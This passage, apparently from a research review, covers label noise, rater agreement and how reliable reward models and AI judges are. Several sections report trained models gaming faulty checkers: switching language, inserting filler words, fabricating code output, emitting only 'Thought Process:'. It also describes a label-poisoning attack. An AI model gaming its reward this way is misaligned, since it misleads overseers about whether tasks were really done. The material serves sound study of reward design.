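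Entropy estimates have the same problem with small numbers of raters. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied this problem in GoEmotions, a collection of comments that annotators labelled using 27 emotions and a neutral option. Each comment had only 3.4 annotators on average. By the standard approximation, an entropy estimate from three ratings of a yes/no label is too low by about a quarter of a bit, and the bias can reach about one bit when there are many possible labels.

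Inoshita compared several ways of correcting the bias and used separate groups of annotators to estimate the ceiling and to test the classifier. The estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, so at least some of the methods overcorrected. The only conclusion that held under every check was that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

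The results varied less, but still considerably, for yes/no labels of offensive language, which are closer to violation labels. A classifier's error was 33%. Even with five annotators per text, estimates of the share of that error due to annotator disagreement ranged from 41% to 64%, depending on the method. The usual two or three ratings per conversation are therefore too few to support a claim that a reward model has reached its ceiling.

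### The ceiling on AUC

Developers often report AUC instead of accuracy because it doesn't require them to choose a cut-off between violation and no violation. Label errors limit it too. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive the effect for errors that depend only on whether a conversation is a real violation and not on anything else in it. In terms of AUC, their result is:

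measured AUC = ½ + (π − π′) × (true AUC − ½)

Here π is the share of real violations among conversations labelled "violation", and π′ is their share among those labelled "no violation". Both groups contain mistakes, so even a perfect model loses points when it ranks a real violation from the second group above a harmless conversation from the first.

With balanced labels and the same error rate e in both directions, π is 1 − e and π′ is e. A perfect model then has a measured AUC of 1 − e, the same as its accuracy ceiling. Both are about 0.86 when alpha is 0.53.

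Sparrow's rule-conditioned classifier had an AUC of 0.85, just below the limit that the formula gives for a single rater. The comparison is only illustrative, because Glaese and colleagues used the stricter of two raters' judgments. Taking the stricter judgment labels more harmless conversations as violations but misses fewer real ones. If half of the conversations were real violations and the raters made independent errors at the rate implied by an alpha of 0.53, the AUC limit would rise to about 0.89.

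The test labels also merged answers about many rules, and nobody knows whether the raters' errors were independent. With only about 160 test dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC would run from roughly 0.79 to 0.91 if violations and non-violations were equally common. The classifier could therefore have been close to its ceiling or well below it.

Rare violations lower the AUC ceiling much further. Under the same assumptions about errors, it equals:

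(1 + κ / √(2a − 1)) / 2

Raw agreement is 0.90 throughout the table, as in the earlier invented examples for kappa, and only the share of labels that are violations changes.

| Violation labels | Kappa | Accuracy of always answering "no violation" | Accuracy ceiling | AUC ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 16% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 8% | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

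In the last row, each rater is wrong about 5% of the time, but harmless conversations are so common that those mislabelled as violations outnumber the real violations. Only 36% of the "violation" labels are correct. A perfect model ranks the mislabelled harmless conversations low, which reduces its AUC to 0.68. Its accuracy is still 95%, but a model that never reports a violation reaches 92%. A developer who saw the low AUC might discard the perfect model, although all the errors are in the labels.

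### How noisy labels affect training

A reward model can have a low ceiling on the test without having learned the raters' errors. Random errors in the training labels follow no consistent pattern, so a model that sees many similar conversations can still learn what their labels have in common, though it needs more labels than it would without those errors.

A learning algorithm in effect compares many candidate models by how often each disagrees with the training labels. Suppose a developer will accept any candidate whose true error rate is below ε. Without label errors, the measured error rate of an unacceptable candidate is at least ε higher than that of a perfect one. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, this minimum gap shrinks to ε(1 − 2e). The uncertainty in a measured error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller gap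 takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

Diochnos presents a theorem that makes this precise for errors that strike every label with equal probability. To choose among N candidates, one of them perfect, and find an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − δ, this many labels are enough:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

For a million candidates, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 14,000 labels as errors become negligible, and 23,300 if raters agree 80% of the time. Large language models don't choose from a fixed list of candidates, so these totals are a poor guide to real training runs. The multiplier is more useful, and it depends only on raw agreement, because (1 − 2e)² equals 2a − 1.

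| Raw agreement | Error rate per rater | Labels needed, compared with error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 1.25 times |
| 0.80 | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 0.765 (kappa 0.53 if balanced) | 14% | 1.9 times |
| 0.685 (kappa 0.37 if balanced) | 20% | 2.7 times |
| 0.60 | 28% | 5 times |

In general, a better algorithm can't remove the need for more examples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of noisy examples a learner needs grows with the same factor, 1 / (1 − 2e)², even when the learner has access to quantum versions of them. The result also covers ordinary learners, because a quantum learner can measure its examples to get ordinary ones.

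At a kappa of 0.53, label errors reduce performance about as much as losing nearly half of an error-free training set. Halving Sparrow's training set lowered its classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.81. The effect would differ for another model or amount of data, but it suggests that moderate random disagreement is tolerable.

The number of labels needed rises steeply when errors concentrate on hard cases. If raters misjudge one type of conversation 45% of the time, the model needs about 100 times as many labels to learn that type. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, by Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, proves that when the error rate varies between items, a method that eventually finds the best classifier for the noisy labels also finds the best one for the true labels. This holds only if raters choose the wrong label less often than the right one for every item.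 If most raters misread a rule in the same way, extra labels will only make the model more confident in the misreading.

When raters split evenly, their labels contain no information about which reading the rule's authors intended. Suppose raters split evenly on remarks like the one about index funds, which appear in 5% of conversations, and are unanimous on everything else. Raw agreement would be 97.5%, but the model could be wrong on the whole 5%, no matter how many labels it was trained on.

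An attacker could create such a split deliberately. Diochnos reproduces a proof by Kearns and Li about an attacker who can replace both the conversation and the label in some training examples. The attacker repeatedly inserts one disputed kind of conversation with the wrong label, until wrong labels for it are as common as right ones. An attacker who controls only a share ε / (1 + ε) of the examples can prevent any algorithm from guaranteeing a true error below ε. For a target error of 5%, that share is 4.8%.

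A reward model can also learn one rater's standard and then be judged by another's. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case limit on the resulting increase in error. If the conversations stay the same, this limit is the highest disagreement rate between any two raters, plus the usual error from limited data. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of responses when they applied OpenAI's Model Spec. A model that reproduced Claude's verdicts perfectly would therefore be wrong on 32.5% of them by o3's standard.

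The increase can be larger if the conversations change. Venkatesh and colleagues show that two raters can give nearly the same ratings on the training data and then disagree sharply when a new group of users brings more of the cases that divide them. For example, raters who agreed about a general chatbot might disagree far more often if a bank deployed it for customers.

### False alarms across many rules

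Small error rates add up for a reward model that checks many rules, as they did for the AI judges that checked 57. If the model wrongly reports a violation of each rule in a share f of harmless conversations, and its errors on different rules are independent, the share of harmless conversations with at least one false alarm over k rules is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a model has a 2% false-alarm rate on each of 20 rules, and its errors are independent, it will flag 33% of harmless conversations for at least one violation. If one conversation in ten broke a rule and the model caught every one, three out of four flagged conversations would be harmless. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.26% per rule.

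The overall rate depends heavily on whether the false alarms are independent. It would be 2% if they all fell on the same conversations and 40% if they never coincided. A model that flags several rules at once when a topic is sensitive would have a rate closer to 2%.

Raters' false alarms compound in the same way when a developer merges their labels. Suppose two raters check each of the 20 rules, each wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, and one report is enough to mark the conversation. If their errors are independent, 55% of harmless conversations would be falsely labeled as violations, and a perfect model would appear to miss a violation in each. Glaese and colleagues merged their test labels this way, although their raters' false-alarm rates are unknown. Testing each rule separately avoids the problem, because a rater with a 2% false-alarm rate then mislabels only 2% of the harmless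 conversations in each test.

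## Can a reward model be better than its raters?

A reward model can be more accurate than any of the raters who labelled its training data if the raters' mistakes are random. A model trained on many similar conversations implicitly averages their labels, which cancels random errors. Averaging doesn't cancel systematic errors, which are shared by raters or depend on the content of a response. Reinforcement learning can make systematic errors far more common, because it steers the chatbot towards responses that raters wrongly approve.

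### Must an unreliable system be invalid?

*A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974) defined a classification's validity as its usefulness for its purposes, which for psychiatric diagnosis included communication and treatment. Spitzer and Fleiss accepted that a reliable system could be invalid, but wrote that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". According to *Diagnostic Reliability* (Blashfield, 1984), their school of psychiatry had come to believe that no science of mental disorders could develop without a reliable classification.

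The claim is true when two raters make independent errors and agree no more often than chance, because their labels then contain no information about the right answer. When agreement is above chance, reliability only sets an upper limit on validity. Under Spearman's square-root limit, for example, a reliability of 0.36 allows a correlation of up to 0.60 with the right answer.

Carey and Gottesman (1978) argued that a low reliability coefficient doesn't by itself invalidate yes/no ratings, such as whether a patient has a symptom. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) includes a calculation that can be used to check this claim. Suppose diagnosticians correctly classify 80% of patients who have a disorder and 80% of those who don't, and make their mistakes independently. Kappa is 0.36 if half of the patients have the disorder but only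 0.17 if a tenth do, although the diagnosticians are equally skilled. Uebersax warned that a researcher who relied on the usual labels for kappa could discard a useful procedure.

But the low kappa does reflect a weakness. If 10 of 100 patients have the disorder, the diagnosticians will correctly diagnose 8 of them and wrongly diagnose 18 of the other 90, so only 31% of positive diagnoses will be right. A second independent positive diagnosis raises the probability that the patient has the disorder to 64%, and a third raises it to 88%. Carey and Gottesman's argument therefore holds for several ratings combined, but it gives little reason to trust a single one.

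Even the square-root limit can fail if raters make the same mistakes less often than they would by chance. Suppose half of a set of conversations contain violations, and three raters each misjudge a separate fifth of the set. Any two of them agree on only 60% of conversations, for a kappa of 0.20, yet each rater's labels have a correlation of 0.60 with the right answers, and a majority vote is always right. Such raters are probably rare, since people tend to find the same cases difficult.

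### How averaging recovers the truth

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of one rating. For Sparrow's specific harm rules, alpha was 0.53, so three raters together would have a reliability of (3 × 0.53) / (1 + 2 × 0.53), or 0.77. The last column of the table also assumes that labels are balanced and that raters err independently and at the same rate.

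| Raters per conversation | Reliability of their average | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.91 | over 99% |

The formula describes how closely the average rating matches the opinion of an unlimited pool of similar raters, so adding raters doesn't correct a misreading that most of the pool shares.

AI judges often share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated reward signals. One of those studies found that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

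A reward model can get much of the benefit of averaging several raters' labels even if each conversation has only one label. Suppose 200 training conversations contain a plain recommendation to buy a particular share, and a different rater labels each one with 86% accuracy. About 172 will be labelled "violation" and 28 "no violation". If the model treats the conversations as alike, it will learn to give each a violation probability of about 86%. With a cut-off of 50%, it will classify all 200 correctly, which none of its raters could be expected to do.

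The benefit of averaging depends on which conversations the model treats as alike. The model has few ratings to average for a rare kind of violation, and it may group a harmless remark about index funds with real financial advice because the wording is similar.

### Random error in reinforcement learning

Random errors need not mislead the chatbot's training either. Suppose raters wrongly report a violation in a fixed share e₀ of harmless responses and miss a fixed share e₁ of violations. Let the true label be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected label is then:

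expected label = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) × true label

If raters flag 5% of harmless responses (e₀ = 0.05) and miss 30% of violations (e₁ = 0.30), the expected label is 0.05 for harmless responses and 0.70 for violations. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.65, which weakens the penalty, but violations still score worse on average as long as e₀ + e₁ is below 1. A reward model that learned these averages would rank responses correctly.

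Gupta and Joshi apply the same equation to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated checker replaces the reward model, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a key or running a program against tests. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, generates several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. The constant e₀ cancels out of that comparison, and the remaining signal is proportional to 1 − e₀ − e₁, known as Youden's J.

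In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed a simplified version of GRPO with fixed error rates. When J is positive, bad responses die out, and errors affect only how long that takes. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, bad responses take over. They found the same turning point when they trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards.

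Real training runs have limited time, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that final scores in the Python experiments fell from 20.8 with clean rewards to about 15 when J was 0.3. Wrongly accepting bad programs lowered the score slightly more (to 14.6) than wrongly rejecting good ones (to 16.0). In another experiment they review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, though the theory predicts only slower learning.

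These experiments put random errors directly into the reward. A reward model fitted to noisy labels, by contrast, normally gives the same response the same score every time. Any mistakes left after its training are therefore systematic for the chatbot, even if they began as random rater errors. More labels can remove those mistakes, but until then the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

### When the error depends on the response

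The argument about order fails when raters' error rates depend on something other than whether the rule was broken. Suppose raters catch 90% of financial advice when the chatbot sounds hesitant but only 20% when it sounds confident, and they also mistake some hesitant general information for advice. Suppose too that the reward is a helpfulness score minus the probability that a rater reports a violation.

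| Response | Breaks the rule? | Helpfulness | Probability of a "violation" label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information, confident | No | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| General information, hesitant | No | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Advice, hesitant | Yes | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Advice, confident | Yes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Raters now report a violation less often for confident advice than for hesitant general information, so the labels rank the two in the wrong order. Confident advice also earns the highest reward. With the earlier fixed error rates, any advice would earn 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, less than the 0.45 for general information.

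A test before training could easily fail to reveal this problem. If only 2% of the chatbot's financial advice sounds confident at first, raters miss about 11% of violations overall. Training then makes confident advice more common because it earns the highest reward. Once nearly all advice is confident, raters miss about 80% of violations, even though they judge each kind of response exactly as before. Venkatesh and colleagues warned about this problem, except that here the training itself changes the conversations.

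Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested such errors on sums with decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known. They built one fault at a time into an otherwise perfect checker and trained two language models on its rewards. Rejecting correct answers mostly only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language.

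Accepting wrong answers was more damaging. Gupta and Joshi found that accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Responses containing "Certainly" usually still included proper working, whereas under the "python" reward the model learned to write code and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the accepted kind of response was at the start and whether it tended to be correct.

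The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. One version accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but made training results worse, probably because it pushed the model into consistently overestimating or underestimating.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports an even wider gap between reward and correctness. The model had to replace a series of digits, but the checker examined only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

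Researchers planted the faults in these experiments, but Gupta and Joshi also describe faults that training exposed in ordinary AI judges. One judge tended to approve phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". As training went on with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%.

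A systematic error doesn't do this damage if the chatbot never finds it or can't reproduce it. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment with eight biases planted in judges, in which the trained models exploited six after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another study, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Such cases matter because the studies that found training robust to checker errors modelled those errors as random, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out.

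### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

A large difference in accuracy usually matters, but a small one is little help in predicting how the chatbot will turn out. In one comparison reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, judges with accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it.

Two studies from 2024 disagreed about how strongly a reward model's accuracy is linked to the results of training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy was the best predictor of how well people liked the trained chatbot. A reward model's scores in its weakest areas seemed to predict this better than its average score, which fits the idea that chatbots exploit weak spots. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between accuracy and results.

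Later evidence mostly supports the second finding. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on its test. Chatbots trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest test score produced the best chatbot. The correlation between reward model and chatbot scores was about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only eight models.

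*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts in words. On one set of test questions, the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the performance of the chatbots trained with them was 0.37. For a score that also depended on whether their reasons were sound, the correlation was 0.95. Accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76%, so it was unlikely to predict much, but the second score did distinguish between models with similar accuracy. A reward model that gives the right verdict for a bad reason may well fail once the chatbot's style changes.

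Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores good and bad responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that training suffered if a reward model was inaccurate or if it gave the chatbot's responses nearly equal scores. The most accurate reward model was not necessarily the best one for training, and the best one differed between chatbots.

Judges with similar overall scores can also make opposite kinds of error. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI judges on 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two per pair: whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. Six AI judges had proposed the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the disputed ones.

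The team's main measure was F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that the judge accepts. The table compares two judges on factual support. The acceptance rates for unsupported claims can be calculated from the other published figures.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Kappa with the reference labels | 0.58 | 0.59 |
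| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | about 14% | about 2% |

The judges score almost the same on F1 and kappa, but chatbots trained with them would probably behave differently. GPT-5.4-mini would reward about one unsupported claim in seven, and a chatbot could learn which kinds it accepts. GPT-OSS-120B would reject nearly half of the properly supported claims, which might teach a chatbot to cite less. These effects are predictions, because Leung and colleagues did not train any chatbots and all of their citations came from one deliberately misleading report.

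All eight judges were also too strict about relevance. They passed between 43% and 72% of sources, compared with 79% in the reference labels. A vote among them would probably be too strict as well, because they all lean the same way. Leung and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about relevance to the rubric's wording, because judging whether a source provided "supporting information" overlapped with judging factual support.

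### How to tell random from systematic error

A developer can look for several signs in the labels.

| Check | Suggests random error | Suggests systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Have the same rater judge a response twice | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same |
| Have ten raters judge each conversation | Nearly every conversation has a clear majority | Many conversations split almost evenly |
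| Compare the wrong answers | They are scattered | The same wrong answer recurs, as in Boberg and colleagues' study |
| Try to predict errors from length, tone or topic | Prediction fails | Prediction succeeds |
| Ask raters how certain they are | They disagree mainly when unsure | They disagree even when certain |
| Measure error rates again later in training | The rates hold steady | The rates change |

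No single check is decisive. An AI judge can give the same answer every time just because it has no randomness. Psychiatrists in *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* disagreed about 19% of patients even when both felt certain. Errors may be easier to predict for long conversations because those are harder to read. It is more worrying if a feature such as a confident tone makes raters miss violations but not report false ones. A rater who is equally strict about every kind of response is less of a concern, because fixed error rates preserve the ranking of responses.

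The ten-rater check follows Uebersax's suggestion to count how many raters give each case a positive label and compare the counts with those expected under different explanations. Ten ratings per conversation separate scattered mistakes from evenly divided opinion much more clearly than four do. For balanced labels with a kappa of 0.53, splits of 5–5 or 6–4 would occur on fewer than 4% of conversations if the mistakes were scattered, and on about 31% if raters were evenly divided on some conversations and unanimous on the rest.

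Most of these checks would miss a mistake that all the raters make, because it causes no disagreement. Moya and colleagues prove a similar limit for automated checkers that accept every correct response. The complete record of prompts, responses and rewards looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong, so somebody has to check the responses independently.

For violation labels, people who know what the rule is for could examine a random sample of responses that the reward model passed. If they find no violations among 100 responses, the true violation rate among passed responses is probably below 3%. They should draw the sample late in training, because confident advice may be too rare at the start to appear in a sample drawn then.

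## Does sharper wording make raters agree more?

Sharper wording often makes raters agree more, sometimes barely and sometimes enough to remove nearly all disagreement. Detailed guidelines that settle particular cases have worked much better than short definitions. Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific harm rules than about a general one, but more than the wording differed between them. Other researchers have isolated the effect of wording better by giving raters the same items with different instructions.

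### Rewriting Claude's earlier rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. The original rules were for choosing the better of two responses, and the researchers reworded each as a requirement for a single response, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five freely downloadable models, all now outdated, then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations followed these rules.

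For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations tested. This overstates how much the models disagree, because a single dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity. If dissent were scattered at random, two models would still agree about 77% of the time on a rule with unanimous verdicts on half of the conversations, which is similar to the rates for the newer judges in EUDAIMONIA. But for two rules, the models were not unanimous on over 85% of conversations. By the same calculation, two models agreed only about 56% of the time on these rules. One requires a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

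He and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of the judges' verdicts on each conversation, averaged over all conversations. With five judges, the entropy is 0 bits when they are unanimous, 0.72 for a 4–1 split and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. A low average means the judges largely agreed, whatever their verdicts were.

In one remedy, the researchers left the rules unchanged and gave all five models a strategy for interpreting them. They adapted 12 such strategies from the principles that American judges use to interpret laws. Under a "narrow" strategy, for example, a model follows the rule's literal text, while under a "broad" one it follows the rule's purpose. On the five most disputed rules, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models received no strategy, but the benefit of using one depended heavily on the rule. Most strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported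 assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 removed more disagreement than it created, because the others also divided the models on conversations where they had previously agreed.

The other remedy was to change the rules themselves. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, acted as all the raters, judging each conversation once under each of 12 reading strategies. The researchers picked the five rules on which these readings conflicted most and had a smaller model rewrite them.

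They tried two ways of rewording rules to reduce disagreement. In the prompting method, the smaller model received a rule and three conversations with conflicting readings, and proposed ten new versions of the rule. The judge applied each version to a set of difficult conversations under all 12 strategies, and the version with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if a round reduced entropy by less than 0.01 bits.

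In the reinforcement-learning method, the researchers used GRPO to train the smaller model to write better revisions. Its reward was:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

The similarity term discouraged large edits. The table gives the best revisions among those that most of the seven human annotators did not consider a substantial change of meaning. Entropy is the average over 5,000 conversations that the researchers did not use in the rewriting.

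| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
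| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.34 | 0.02 |

These are large reductions. If one of the 12 readings differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.41 bits, so an average of 0.02 means the readings conflicted on at most about 5% of conversations. Under the original rule on long-term risks, they must have conflicted on at least a third of conversations.

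The revisions about torture, rights and freedoms turned a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains much of their effect. If a user asks for a cake recipe, whether the response "discourages and opposes" torture depends on how literally the judge reads the rule, but no sensible judge would say it promotes torture. The revision also changes what the rule requires of a response that does discuss torture.

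The near-zero figures describe agreement between 12 readings by one model, and separate models can disagree for other reasons. For example, the five models disagreed about the equality rule on over 85% of conversations, yet it was among the most stable rules when Qwen applied the different strategies, with an average entropy of at most 0.03 bits. Revising a rule so that one model's readings agree might therefore not reduce disagreement between models. He and colleagues tested the revised rules only with Qwen.

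### Rewriting only the disputed criteria

In a newer experiment, *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google scored items from three public datasets. The researchers first divided each dataset's rubric into smaller criteria, 75 in all, and had the models apply them to a fifth of the items. An editing model then rewrote the criteria that had caused the most disagreement, sometimes adding examples of a clear pass and a clear failure. As a control, it edited an equal number of other criteria in the same way. This helps show whether any gain came from rewriting the most disputed criteria or whether added detail and examples would have helped on any criteria.

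On news summaries, alpha among the five judges was 0.58 with the original rubric, 0.65 after edits to the disputed criteria and 0.57 after the control edits. The editor was a Claude model, so it could have favoured wording that the Claude judges interpret similarly. But average kappa also rose, from 0.58 to 0.65, among three small judges from three different companies. The criteria the judges disagreed on evidently did need clarifying.

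The method did not clearly increase agreement on the other two datasets, which contained medical conversations and casual dialogues. The medical result is weak evidence about rewriting, because the editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria. Those 5 applied to 15% of the items, and the editor added no examples to them. Although the judges of news summaries agreed more with each other, agreement with human ratings didn't detectably change on any of the three datasets.

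Han and Kim also found an error that clearer wording could plausibly prevent. A response meets one medical criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges passed a response that consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Rules such as "Do not offer financial advice" carry the same risk, because a judge might answer "yes" to mean either that the response followed the rule or that it gave advice. Asking "Does the response offer financial advice?" would remove that ambiguity.

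### Definitions and detailed guidelines

In one study, adding definitions reduced the average gap between AI raters' scores by only about an eighth. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, asked AI models to place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. Gemini and Grok first saw only the labels at the two ends of each scale, and later rated the same parties with written definitions. The average gap between their scores fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points. Among eight models that rated a random sample of 204 items, it fell from 2.43 to 2.12.

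Some individual scores changed much more. Without a definition, one model gave the Israeli party Likud +4 for its commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because the party takes part in elections. The score fell to −3 once the model had the definition, which specified that conduct in power also counts.

The widest disagreements had other causes, which three AI coders classified for the 22 widest on a scale from "anti-regime" to "pro-regime". They attributed 64% to models interpreting the same facts differently, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. One difference in interpretation concerned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew Syria's government and then took its place. Five models gave it −9 or −10 and four gave it between +7 and +8. Some took "the regime" to mean the government the group had toppled, and others took it to mean the one the group now ran.

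Gara concludes that no sharper definition can remove the interpretive disagreements, because deciding which regime counts is a political judgement. That is a good reason for a researcher not to decide, but a definition that specified the government in power on the day of rating would still settle which regime counts. Developers who write rules for their own chatbots have the authority to make such choices, even if other people dislike them.

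Short definitions have helped human raters even less. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2016) asked two groups to judge tweets about refugees and showed only one group a definition of hate speech. Reading the definition led raters to partly align their own opinions with it, but did not make their ratings more reliable. Reliability was very low overall, with alpha below 0.3.

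Raters may disagree partly because they don't know whose opinion they are supposed to give. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2022) distinguishes between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines. Descriptive guidelines invite raters to give their own views, which suits a developer who wants to know how opinions vary. Prescriptive guidelines tell every rater to apply the same view, which suits a developer who wants consistent labels for a rule. Raters who disagree under descriptive guidelines may all have done the task correctly, but disagreement under prescriptive guidelines means that somebody made a mistake or the guidelines left a question open.

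Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by assigning 60 people at random to three groups, which labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Question | Guidance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None beyond the question | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 0.78 |

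This is strong evidence that wording can make people agree more, because the groups differed only in their instructions. Asking people to apply a common standard did not improve agreement until the guidelines explained the standard in detail, which suggests why the definition in the 2016 experiment failed. If the labels were balanced, the rise in kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 would raise a reward model's accuracy ceiling from 0.60–0.72 to 0.89–0.94.

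Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, achieved a smaller gain by revising their instructions after pilot rounds. Their annotators judged whether AI answers to questions about images were correct. In the pilots, some objected to debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't make that clear. The new instructions told annotators to look for major, objective errors, including serious omissions, and described the main types, such as misreading the image or making a flawed inference.

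All three annotators agreed on 75% of answers, up from 61%. This implies that agreement between any two of them rose from 74% to 83%. Practice may explain part of the gain, because Yasunaga and colleagues compared successive rounds of annotation rather than parallel groups.

### Examples and separate questions

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, studied whether better instructions make AI judges agree more with people. They had two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, score student essays and chatbot responses to instructions, all of which people had already scored. They edited only the models' rubrics, so the human scores stayed the same.

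The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order every pair of texts. Tau is 1 if they order all the pairs the same way and −1 if they order them all in opposite ways. For word choice in one set of essays, tau between GPT-4o and the human scores was 0.44 when the model scored all the criteria in one request and 0.45 when it scored each criterion separately. It rose to 0.55 when the model also received three scored examples and some context. The same edit can reduce another model's agreement with the human scores. For Llama, adding the examples and context lowered tau on word choice from 0.55 to 0.51.

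Putting each question in a separate request made the most difference for the chatbot responses, where the judges answered yes/no questions about whether a response had met each part of an instruction. GPT-4o's tau was 0.17 when it answered all the questions together and 0.46 when it answered them one at a time. The models had answered "yes" too often when given the questions together. Liao and colleagues found similar leniency in judges that checked 57 rules at once.

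Examples slightly improved an AI judge's agreement with human graders in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a study of software for rubric-based scoring. The judge decided whether students' chemistry answers met short yes/no criteria. Giving it five marked answers raised agreement from 78.0% to 80.7%. This corrected 54 of 819 decisions but introduced errors in 32 others.

### Splitting criteria into smaller parts

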